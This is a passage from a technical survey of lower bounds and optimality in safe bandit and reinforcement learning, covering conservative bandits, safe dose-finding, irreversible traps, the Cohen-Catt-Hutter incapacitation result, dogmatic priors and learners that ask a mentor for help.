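| 100 | 3.5 | 1 in 54 |

The factor grows only like the logarithm of K, and an existing algorithm, *Successive Rejects* (2010), comes within a constant of it. The algorithm eliminates arms in stages and, for normal arms, falls short of the oracle by a factor of order ln K. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, had already found that a learner who doesn't know how hard the problem is loses a factor of order ln K, and that a learner with a fixed error level doesn't. The claim in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) is compatible with this because it holds only up to logarithmic factors.

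With a fixed budget, therefore, an algorithm can have the best worst-case performance, but no algorithm can be fastest on every instance. Degenne suggests looking for methods that do worse on very easy instances to do better on the ones that matter, which requires someone to decide which instances matter.

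## When unsafe actions are forbidden during learning

In best-arm identification, the learner may sample a terrible arm any number of times. Companies that test web pages on real customers and doctors who test doses on patients often can't allow that. They need an action-safe learner, whose actions satisfy a constraint while it is still learning.

An error-safe test is slow because it has to wait for enough evidence. An action-safe learner can also be slow because the most informative experiments may be forbidden. To prove that such a learner is the fastest, we have to bound how much any learner could find out from the permitted actions.

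### A budget for experiments

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that earns a steady income from its website. The manager suspects other versions of the site would earn more. But the company needs cash, so its total revenue must never fall more than 10% below what the current site would have earned.

In the mathematical version, the current site is a default arm with a known mean reward μ₀, and there are K new arms with unknown means between 0 and 1. Write β for the permitted shortfall, here 0.1. After every round t, the means of the arms chosen so far must add up to at least

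(1 − β) μ₀ t.

The constraint concerns the means of the chosen arms, so a run of bad luck with a good arm doesn't violate it.

The *budget* is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum. Suppose μ₀ is 0.5. Each round with the default arm adds 0.5 to the total and 0.45 to the minimum, so the budget rises by 0.05. A new arm lowers the budget by 0.05 if its mean is 0.4 and by 0.45 if its mean is 0, but raises it by 0.15 if its mean is 0.6.

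The learner doesn't know the new arms' means, so it can't calculate its budget exactly. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, *Conservative UCB*, uses a cautious estimate. Each round goes as follows:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the mean of every new arm.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper limit as the candidate. (An ordinary algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", would simply play this arm.)
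3. Calculate what the budget would be after playing the candidate if every new arm's mean were at its lower limit.
4. Play the candidate if this number is not negative. Otherwise, play the default arm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true means in every round. The true budget is then never negative, so the algorithm is action-safe with high probability.

An untested arm has a lower limit of 0, so in the example the algorithm plays the default arm for nine rounds and tries a new arm in the tenth. If the lower limits stayed at 0, it would keep giving new arms a tenth of the rounds, like a company that tests a new page on 10% of its visitors. But the limits rise as samples accumulate, so further experiments use less of the estimated budget. Once an arm's lower limit is above 0.45, playing it adds to the estimated budget.

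### The extra regret

The regret after n rounds is n times the best arm's mean minus the sum of the chosen arms' means. Without a safety constraint, good algorithms have a worst-case regret of order √(Kn), up to logarithmic factors.

An obvious way to make such an algorithm safe is to play the default arm until the budget covers all the regret the algorithm might incur, and then start learning. The budget grows by βμ₀ per round, so this takes about √(Kn)/(βμ₀) rounds, each of which may add to the regret. The constraint then multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(βμ₀), which is 20 in the example.

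Conservative UCB mixes saving with learning, and its regret is at most of order

√(Kn) + K/(βμ₀),

again up to logarithmic factors. The constraint adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. With four new arms and a million rounds, and without the constants and logarithms, the first term is 2,000 and the second is 80. For the method that saves first, the figure is 40,000.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no safe learner can avoid the extra term. The argument depends on new arms that are very close to the default:

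- Suppose that every new arm is worse than the default by a small amount Δ. The default is then the best arm, and the constraint limits the total regret to βμ₀n.
- To find out whether a new arm is worse by Δ or better by Δ, a learner needs at least about 1/(4Δ²) samples of it. Testing all K arms this thoroughly costs K/(4Δ) in regret.
- If Δ is less than K/(4βμ₀n), this cost exceeds the limit, so the learner can't test every arm enough.
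- Suppose that an arm it has neglected is actually better than the default by Δ. The learner will often miss it, and then loses about Δ in every round. With Δ at its largest value, the loss over n rounds is about K/(4βμ₀).

The full proof gives a smaller constant, about K/(51βμ₀), and also recovers the unconstrained bound of order √(Kn). This lower bound applies to safe methods, and Conservative UCB matches it up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The result is for the worst case, and Wu and colleagues leave open the best regret for each particular set of means.

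The proof applies the constraint only to the total after the last round, so a learner that must satisfy the constraint at every moment has the same worst-case order of regret as one that must satisfy it only at the end. In simulations, however, an earlier algorithm by Tor Lattimore that satisfies the constraint only at the end did much better because it could explore early.

The guarantee is also loose at ordinary sample sizes. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the default arm has a mean of 0.5, one new arm has 0.6 and three have 0.4, so always playing the default arm loses 0.1 per round. With β = 0.1, the theorem's bound on the regret falls below this loss only after more than 70,000 rounds. The simulated regret was much lower than the bound, and over time the algorithm did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

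### Never falling far behind a trusted policy

So far, each arm's mean reward has stayed the same. In an *adversarial* bandit problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, including one designed to mislead the learner. Wu and colleagues give a safe algorithm for this case, but the extra term in its regret is of order K/(βμ₀)², so halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the term. They could not determine whether this dependence is necessary.

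*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a constraint in the adversarial setting under which the learner's expected total loss may exceed that of a trusted baseline by at most a constant, no matter how long it runs. This is stricter than permitting a 10% shortfall, because that allowance grows with every round.

If the baseline always plays the same arm, this constraint makes learning practically impossible. Lattimore proved in 2015 that any learner satisfying it has worst-case regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. The learner has to play the baseline's arm almost all the time, so it can't detect when another arm has become better.

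Müller and colleagues avoided this result by assuming that the baseline chooses arms at random and gives each a positive probability. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities. The learner can then collect information about every arm by following the baseline, and the regret that the safety constraint adds depends on p. Hu and colleagues report that the earlier paper proved a lower bound of order √(T/p) on the regret of any learner that satisfies the constraint, while its own algorithm had a regret of order √T/p. Prudent-Banker matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

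A rough calculation explains this rate. A learner that stays close to the baseline samples the rarest arm about pT times. With that many samples, it can't detect an advantage much smaller than 1/√(pT). If it misses an advantage of this size in each of T rounds, it loses T/√(pT) = √(T/p) in total reward.

With K arms, p is at most 1/K. If the baseline chooses all the arms equally often, the bound is of order √(KT), the same as without a constraint. If there are 100 arms and p is 0.001, the safety constraint raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2. Over 50,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is then about 7,100 instead of 2,200. The earlier algorithm's guarantee is about 224,000, which is useless because a learner that loses at most 1 per round can't lose more than 50,000.

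Prudent-Banker mixes the baseline with an ordinary learning algorithm. Let R be a bound on that algorithm's regret. At first the algorithm gets only a 1/R share of the decisions, so the mixture can fall behind the baseline by at most about 1 in total. When the data show that the baseline is worse than some alternative by more than a set threshold, a new phase begins and the learning algorithm's share doubles.

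The doublings are safe because the learner has already gained enough to limit its overall loss. If the k-th phase ends in a doubling, the learner has beaten the baseline during that phase by at least 2^(k−1) in expectation. Otherwise, it falls behind by at most 2^(k−1). Suppose the fourth phase is the last. The learner may lose up to 8 during it, but it gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in the first three, so it is at most 1 behind overall. The same bound holds for any number of phases.

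The algorithm also handles feedback that arrives late, such as when a patient's response takes weeks to appear. Missing results can make the baseline look worse than it is, so the threshold for doubling has to be higher. If D is the sum of all the delays, the regret increases by a term of order √(D/p), and the permitted loss against the baseline is of order ln D instead of constant. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same √(D/p) term, so their algorithm is close to the best possible with delays too.

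### Borrowing a lower bound

These constraints apply to running totals, so a learner can take a very bad action if its earlier results were good enough. That may be acceptable for revenue, but it is harder to defend in a clinical trial, where one patient's good result doesn't make up for another's injury.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) applies the constraint to each action separately. In every round, the chosen arm's expected reward must be above a fixed threshold with high probability. An arm is now a list of numbers, such as the amounts of several treatments in a mixture, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The learner starts with one baseline arm whose expected reward is known to be above the threshold.

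Because rewards are linear, the learner can explore by moving a small fraction of the way from a known safe arm towards a random arm. This changes the expected reward by at most that fraction of the largest possible difference between two arms' expected rewards. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the baseline's expected reward is 2.24, the threshold is 80% of this, or about 1.79, and any two arms' expected rewards differ by at most 2. The learner can therefore move up to 22.4% of the way from the baseline towards any arm without falling below the threshold.

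As the estimates of the weights improve, more arms become provably safe. The algorithm plays the arm that looks best if that arm is provably safe and it has explored enough. Otherwise it explores. After T rounds it has explored about √T times. Because the permitted arms form a rounded region, a small error in the estimated weights reduces the reward by only about the square of that error. Exploring and exploiting therefore contribute similar amounts of regret, and the total regret is at most of order √T ln T.

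To show that this is nearly optimal, Khezeli and Bitar use a lower bound of order √T that earlier papers had proved for linear bandits without safety constraints. The bound holds for every learner, including safe ones, so it applies here without any analysis of the constraint. The method is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible growth in T.

A borrowed lower bound can't show how much regret the safety constraint makes unavoidable. Suppose the threshold moves closer to the baseline, so the learner can move only half as far towards a random arm. Each exploratory round then gives about a quarter as much information, so the algorithm needs about four times as many. This increases the constant in its regret but not the order in T. The borrowed bound doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether a better safe algorithm would avoid the increase.

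Constraining every action, rather than only the cumulative reward, can also increase early regret. In the simulation, the algorithm that checked each action stayed above the threshold throughout 250 runs. An algorithm that constrained only its cumulative reward fell below the threshold early on, but its regret grew more slowly at first.

### Giving the learner more power

Another way to get a lower bound for safe learners is to prove one for a more powerful class of learners. If those learners need a certain number of samples, safe learners need at least as many. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) does this for a problem about drugs and doses.

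There are d drugs, and the learner chooses a drug and a dose for each patient. At dose a, drug i has an average benefit of aθ_i and average side effects of aμ_i, both measured with noise. The learner doesn't know θ_i or μ_i, but it knows a low dose of each drug that is safe. The probability that it ever gives a dose whose average side effects exceed a limit γ must be at most δ. The highest safe dose of drug i is γ/μ_i, which gives an average benefit of γθ_i/μ_i. The goal is to find the drug for which this benefit is largest, with a probability of at most δ of naming the wrong drug.

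The more powerful learner receives a list of the doses that it may use. This list contains exactly the safe doses, but the learner isn't told so, because the highest dose on the list would then reveal μ_i. It can use any of these doses at once, while a safe learner first has to establish that they are safe. If the noise has variance 1 and there is no other limit on the doses, Wang and colleagues prove that even this learner needs an average of at least

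(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + θ_*²/μ_*² + θ_i²/μ_i²) / Δ_i²

samples. The sum runs over all the drugs except the best, which has the values θ_* and μ_*, and Δ_i is the difference between the best drug's highest safe benefit and drug i's.

The 1 in the numerator is the usual term for comparing benefits. The other two terms come from having to locate the safety limits. For drug i, an error of one unit in measuring the side effects at the highest safe dose shifts the estimate of the drug's highest safe benefit by θ_i/μ_i units.

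Wang and colleagues' first experiment includes a case with five drugs and γ = 1. The highest safe benefits are 1 for the best drug, 0.6 for the second and 0.2 for each of the others. With unit noise and δ = 5%, the formula gives a minimum of about 34 samples. Without the terms for side effects, it gives about 15, so not knowing the safety limits more than doubles the lower bound.

In each round, the algorithm tests every remaining drug at the highest dose it has proved safe, using enough patients to halve the previous round's measurement error. It then calculates a new safe dose and drops any drug that can no longer be the best. Higher doses are more informative because the effects grow with the dose while the noise doesn't.

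The safe dose can rise quickly. For example, if the true limit is 1, the starting dose is 0.1, and the estimates are exactly right, the next five doses are 0.17, 0.40, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.97. The algorithm never has to reach the limit for a poor drug, because it can drop the drug as soon as its best possible benefit is below what another drug is sure to provide.

When there is no other limit on the doses, the main term in the algorithm's sample size matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. So the safe learner does almost as well as the more powerful one if the differences between the drugs are small. But the upper bound also contains terms that depend on γ and the starting doses. One of them is proportional to 1/γ⁸ for each drug, which is about 15,000 if γ is 0.3. These terms don't grow as the differences shrink, so they become negligible when the differences are small enough,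 but in a realistic trial they could be larger than the rest of the bound.

The lower bound can't show whether these terms are necessary. The more powerful learner can start at any safe dose, so its minimum leaves out the time needed to work up from a low one. That extra time is what makes the safe problem different from the ordinary one.

Wang and colleagues also study drugs whose benefits and side effects rise with the dose but not in a straight line. In this case, a learner that stays strictly below the limit can't rule out a sudden jump in benefit just beneath it. They therefore let the learner exceed the limit slightly, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows as the allowed excess shrinks. They give no lower bound for this version.

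### Checking an answer and finding it

Some lower bounds are too low because they count only the samples needed to confirm a known answer. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) reports such a gap. Its learner is not action-safe, because it may test unsafe options and only its final choice has to be safe. But this problem would be at least as great if the tests had to be safe too.

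To show that an option isn't the best safe one, a learner can prove either that it is unsafe or that some safe option is better. In one of Camilleri and colleagues' examples, the first option is clearly safe and has the highest value. The second is almost as valuable but very unsafe, and the third is only just unsafe but has a low value. The learner can easily show that the second option is unsafe and that the third is worse than the first. Showing instead that the second is worse than the first, or that the third is unsafe, would take a very large number of samples.

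When the options share ingredients, the two kinds of proof can require different experiments. Suppose product A contains 0.25 units of the first ingredient and 0.5 of the second, while product B contains 0.75 and 0.51. Each test measures one ingredient's contribution to both value and danger. In fact, all the value comes from the first ingredient and all the danger from the second, and the safety limit is 0.505. B is more valuable but slightly unsafe, so A is the right answer.

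To compare the values of A and B, a learner should spend about 98% of its tests on the first ingredient, because the products hardly differ in the second. To show that B is unsafe, it should spend about 60% on the first ingredient and 40% on the second. It has to test the first ingredient too, because it doesn't know that this ingredient is harmless. Showing that B is unsafe takes nearly nine times as many tests with the 98% split as with the 60% split.

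Camilleri and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learner, but it equals the number of samples needed by an oracle who knows which option is best and whether each of the others is easier to exclude by its value or by its danger. A real learner has to estimate both until one is enough to exclude an option, and the upper bound for their algorithm includes the samples for both estimates. The two bounds have a similar form but don't match.

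They suspect that the lower bound is too low and that the algorithm is close to the best possible. They conjecture that the technique Simchowitz and colleagues used for ordinary best-arm identification would give a lower bound close to the algorithm's upper bound, but they leave the proof for later work.

An existing lower bound shows that finding a nearly best option can take on the order of d²/ε² samples in the worst case, where d is the number of ingredients and ε is the permitted error. The algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors on the hardest known instance. By this standard, finding the best safe option is no harder than finding the best option overall. The open question is about easier instances, where choosing experiments well should save the most samples.

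### Constraints on a whole sequence of actions

In a bandit problem, an action doesn't affect the next situation. Reinforcement learning drops this assumption. A *Markov decision process* has S states and A actions, and each action affects both the reward and the next state. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state. In a *constrained* process, each step also has a cost, and the expected total cost over an episode of H steps must stay below a limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to finish its rounds quickly while using limited energy.

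*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives separate bounds for a final policy that may violate the constraint slightly and for one that may not violate it at all. In both cases, the policy's expected reward must be within ε of the best possible. If its expected cost may also exceed the limit by ε, the number of episodes needed is of order

S A H³ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. This equals the lower bound for processes without constraints, so it is another borrowed bound, and the constraint costs nothing in the order. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number is of order

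S A H⁵ / (ε² ζ²),

where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. The matching lower bound comes from learners with a simulator, which can try any action in any state on demand. An ordinary learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there, so this is a bound for a more powerful class.

We can see where the extra factor of H²/ζ² comes from by adding a safety margin. Suppose we stay below the limit by x to allow for errors in the estimated costs. We can do this by following the most cautious policy in a fraction x/ζ of the episodes and the best policy in the rest. If each step's reward is at most 1, this gives up at most H × x/ζ in reward. To lose no more than ε, x must be about εζ/H. The cost estimates must then be accurate to within εζ/H instead of ε, which takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes. With 10 steps per episode, that is 100 times as many when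 ζ is 1 and 10,000 times as many when ζ is 0.1.

These guarantees concern the policy the learner returns at the end. The policies it tries along the way may break the constraint, so the factor H²/ζ² applies to finding a safe policy, not to staying safe while learning. A learner that had to respect the limit in every episode would need to start with a known safe policy, like the baselines in the bandit problems.

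### The reachable safe set

Other methods start from a few settings known to be safe and expand outwards. Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos and colleagues introduced one such method, *SafeOpt*, in 2015. It looks for the best-performing setting and must never try one whose safety measure is below a threshold. The safety measure can be any function that doesn't change too abruptly, so measuring it at one setting gives information about nearby settings.

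Suppose a drug is dangerous above a dose of 5, and the safety margin at dose a is 5 − a. The learner doesn't know this formula, only that the margin can't fall by more than 2 for each unit of dose. At a dose of 2, it measures a margin of 3, so every dose up to 3.5 must be safe. At 3.5, it measures a margin of 1.5, so every dose up to 4.25 must be safe. Each measurement halves the distance between the highest dose known to be safe and 5.

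The *reachable safe set* contains all the settings that a learner can eventually prove safe in this way. It may leave out some safe settings. If doses between 5 and 7 are dangerous but those between 7 and 8 are safe and far more effective, the learner will never try the higher doses, because it can't prove they are safe without first trying the dangerous ones. SafeOpt therefore guarantees that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting and, after a finite number of measurements, finds a setting close to the best one in the reachable safe set.

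This guarantee is a form of consistency with a time limit, and it doesn't show that SafeOpt learns fastest. Wang and colleagues observed in 2021 that neither SafeOpt nor its 2018 successor, StageOpt, had a matching lower bound. Neither algorithm had a rule for stopping once it had found the best setting. Khezeli and Bitar add that such methods lacked upper bounds on their total regret.

Wang and colleagues also argue that SafeOpt can waste samples finding the safety limit of an option that is clearly not the best. They added a stopping rule to SafeOpt and compared this version with their own algorithm in a simulated search for the best of several drugs. SafeOpt needed about twice as many samples. This shows that another method can be faster on these problems, but not how fast a safe method could be.

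In the dose example, we can find a lower bound on the number of measurements needed if the measurements have no noise. After measuring a margin of 3 at a dose of 2, a learner can't safely try anything above 3.5, because the margin might be falling as fast as possible. Every safe learner faces the same limit, and measuring at a lower dose never lets it go further at the next step. So taking the largest provably safe step each time is the fastest way to approach 5. With these steps, a learner that starts at 2 measures at 2, 3.5, 4.25, 4.625 and 4.8125 before it can try a dose within 0.1 of 5, so any safe learner that starts there needs at least five measurements first.

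A general lower bound would have to combine this sequence of forced steps with the noise in each measurement. It would also have to allow for learners that expand the safe set only in promising directions, since a fast learner doesn't need to map the whole set. Bounds for more powerful learners, which can use every safe setting from the start, don't help account for the forced steps because those learners can skip them.

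## When a mistake cannot be undone

In the dose example, each measurement limits how dangerous the next dose can be, but for some actions, earlier measurements provide no such limit. Suppose a learner has a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 per round and a button that nobody has ever pressed. In one world, pressing the button gives a reward of 1 in that round and every later one. In another, it gives 0 forever, whatever the learner does next. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so the learner can tell them apart only by pressing the button.

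Pressing the button lets a learner find the best action in the first world but ruins it in the second. A learner that never presses the button is safe in both worlds, but it isn't consistent, because it never finds the best action in the first.

Choosing at random doesn't help. Let p be the probability that the learner ever presses the button. Until it does, its data are the same in both worlds, so p is the same in both. If the chance of ruin in one world must be at most 5%, the chance of finding the best action in the other is also at most 5%, however long the learner runs. In terms of the earlier lower bounds, each pull of the lever gives zero nats of evidence about the button, so no number of pulls is enough.

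A claim to be the fastest safe and consistent learner compares the members of a class, and in this example the class is empty.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version without a safe lever. In one world, the first action gives a reward of 1 per round, and the second leads to a *trap*, a state that the learner can never leave and where the reward is always 0. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. If the learner starts with the first action with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is about (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. In at least one of them, its expected regret is therefore about T/2 or more, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

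Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the usual ways of doing this. Some theories assume that the learner can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it periodically. Others measure only how well the learner does from wherever it has ended up. A learner in a trap does well by this standard, because no action there is better than any other.

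### Agents that try everything

Even this lenient standard conflicts with safety, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. Their learner could be in any *computable* environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program can calculate as accurately as we like. The environment may depend on the whole history, and it never resets. A learner is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment and with probability one,

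V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history h gets longer. V(h) is the learner's expected future reward after h, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. In the *weak* version, only the average of this difference over time has to tend to zero.

This condition is a form of consistency. A learner that has pressed the button in the world where it is fatal satisfies the condition, because nothing could do better from there, but a learner that pulls the lever forever fails it in the other world, where the difference stays at 0.5.

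The theorem assumes that the learner's value doesn't approach 1 in the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the *No Heaven Assumption*. The learner may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the future that matters to it. The proof for the strong version shows that such a learner has to try everything:

- Take any computable plan of finitely many steps and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the learner carries out the plan in that situation nine times and never again.
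- Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth attempt, after which every reward is 1. This environment is also computable, so the learner has to do well in it too.
- The learner never makes the tenth attempt. It therefore gets the same data in both environments and behaves in the same way.
- In the second environment, it is repeatedly one attempt away from a value of 1, while its own value stays lower. The difference doesn't tend to zero, so the learner isn't asymptotically optimal.
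- An asymptotically optimal learner must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often.

Some of these plans may be dangerous. If a plan destroys the learner with probability at least ε at each attempt, the chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. With ε = 1%, the chance of survival is below 1% after 460 attempts.

So with probability one, either something destroys the learner or it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*. For the weak version, they prove that, with probability one, either something destroys the learner or these opportunities do not recur in a positive fraction of all rounds.

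"Incapacitated" is a strong word for what the theorem proves, because the theorem doesn't distinguish a locked-up learner from one that has reached a place where nothing can harm it. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world couldn't lose access to every means of destruction without losing much of its ability to act.

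The result also depends on how many environments the learner must allow for. No evidence can rule out a computable environment in which the next attempt leads to permanent bliss. If the learner had to do well only in environments where it can always return to any earlier state, nothing would be fatal and the conflict would disappear. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and says this was when he realised that asymptotic optimality was out of the question for him.

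### Relying on a prior

An obvious response is to require *Bayes-optimality* instead. A Bayes-optimal learner starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. It can decide that a risk isn't worth taking, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. But its decision depends on the prior as well as the data.

In the button example, let q be the prior probability of the good world. Pressing the button has an expected value of q and the lever has a value of 0.5, so the learner presses the button if q is above 0.5. Nothing the learner sees before pressing can change q, so learners with q = 0.4 and q = 0.6 will disagree forever, even though both are Bayes-optimal.

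Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian learner stops exploring even though nothing is dangerous. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior probability is 1/2 that the second action always gives 0 and 1/4 that it gives 1 from the start, with the rest spread over later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single trial of the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worth making.

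Now suppose the learner tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103, and another trial has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the learner should stop trying it. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the learner will never find out, even though a failed trial would have reduced its total reward by only half a unit.

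The prior can have a much larger effect than this. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, whose prior gives every computable environment a positive probability. For any computable policy, however poor, they construct what they call a *dogmatic prior*. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.

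While the agent follows the policy, this environment makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so the agent gets no evidence against it. If the environment has a weight of 99%, departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.01. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so.

For example, the policy might predict only every third bit of a binary sequence correctly, which scores 1/3. Random guessing would score 1/2, yet an agent with this prior keeps following the policy and is Bayes-optimal. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but excluding them requires a definition of a natural prior. They report that a 2010 attempt to find one failed.

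### Why every policy is undominated

Another standard, being undominated, doesn't need a prior. When we compare policies by expected reward, it is also called *Pareto optimality*. A similar standard excluded some wasteful learners in Gold's language-learning problem. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so there the standard doesn't exclude any.

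The proof constructs an environment in which a given policy beats its rival:

- Suppose that a rival does better than policy A in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both could have reached.
- Construct an environment that first reproduces this history. If the agent then takes A's action, it receives 1 for ever, and otherwise it receives 0 for ever.
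- This environment is computable even if A isn't, because a program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.
- A does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate A.

The button example shows the same thing with only two worlds. A learner with discount factor γ that presses the button after t pulls of the lever has a value of 0.5 + 0.5γ^t in the good world and 0.5 − 0.5γ^t in the bad one. The two values add up to 1, so any policy that does better in one world does worse in the other by the same amount. Pressing at once, pressing after ten rounds and never pressing are therefore all undominated.

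Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. The result still holds, but an agent that chooses its actions at random is also Pareto optimal.

### Asking someone who knows

If the learner can ask somebody who knows what the button does, one reliable answer is enough for it to tell the two worlds apart. It can then press the button in the good world and leave it alone in the bad one. Learners that start from a known safe set also depend on outside information, but they get it all in advance.

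Asking the adviser in every round would be safe if the adviser is safe, but the learner would never become independent. We therefore want to keep both the regret and the number of questions small.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called *Mentee*, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It has a prior over environments and over the mentor's possible policies, and it is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more by watching. The prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's, provided Mentee doesn't keep looking further and further ahead.

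These results hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence. They also don't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

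### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy proves a rate for a similar arrangement, *delegative reinforcement learning*. In each round the learner either acts or delegates to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The environment has finitely many states. The learner has N hypotheses, one of them true, and each describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The advisor must meet two conditions:

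- It never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, so it never enters a trap.
- In every state, it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some fixed ε.

The advisor can be mediocre. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor that acts at random qualifies, so a learner that always delegated to the advisor could have high regret.

The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a block of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under each remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe; otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

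The learner gains information by delegating because the remaining hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. Each delegation provides, on average, information of order at least ηε. The learner starts with ln N nats of uncertainty, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times on average. The risk that it discards the true hypothesis and then takes a fatal action is small, at most of order ηN.

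With a discount factor of γ, the learner's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy chooses η to balance the different sources of regret. The regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then at most a constant times

(1 − γ)^(1/4),

and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with high probability. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls by a factor of 10 and the number of delegations rises by a factor of 10. The proportion of rounds that the learner delegates therefore tends to zero.

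The constant grows a little faster than N^1.5. If we ignore a numerical factor that Kosoy doesn't specify, then with ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 10%, the bound falls below 1 only for horizons longer than about 28 million rounds. The scaled regret never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative for shorter horizons.

These upper bounds show that the regret vanishes, but not that the power 1/4 is the best possible. The two-world argument shows only that the learner may need to ask at least one question.

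### Avoiding catastrophe in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's learner can return to the same state many times, but a doctor never sees two identical patients. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. In each round, the learner sees an input, such as a list of measurements, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

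Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T rounds, and the regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's. The learner never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, under which copying the mentor's action for a different input changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

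Even under this assumption, the worst-case regret tends to 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into 10,000 equal sections. There are two actions, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which one is safe there. The danger of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/20,000 in the middle. An answer in one section gives no information about any other.

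Suppose there are a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It never asks a question in at least 9,000 sections, and there it chooses the wrong action about half the time. If L is 1, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average danger of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would be so mild that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least about a 60% chance.

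The learner can succeed if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give two sufficient conditions:

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner that sees the right answer after every guess.
- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which it contains every combination of answers. The inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning that they come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on any small set.

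For example, suppose the mentor operates whenever one measurement is above some threshold. The VC dimension is 1, because no threshold makes the mentor operate on the lower of two measurements but not the higher. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always choose the next input from the range where the threshold might still lie.

Their algorithm takes a weighted vote among candidate policies. It asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the vote. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is far from every stored input for which the mentor chose that action. The vote makes mistakes rare, and the second rule limits the danger of each one. The total danger is at most the number of mistakes times the danger of the worst one, and this product tends to zero as T grows.

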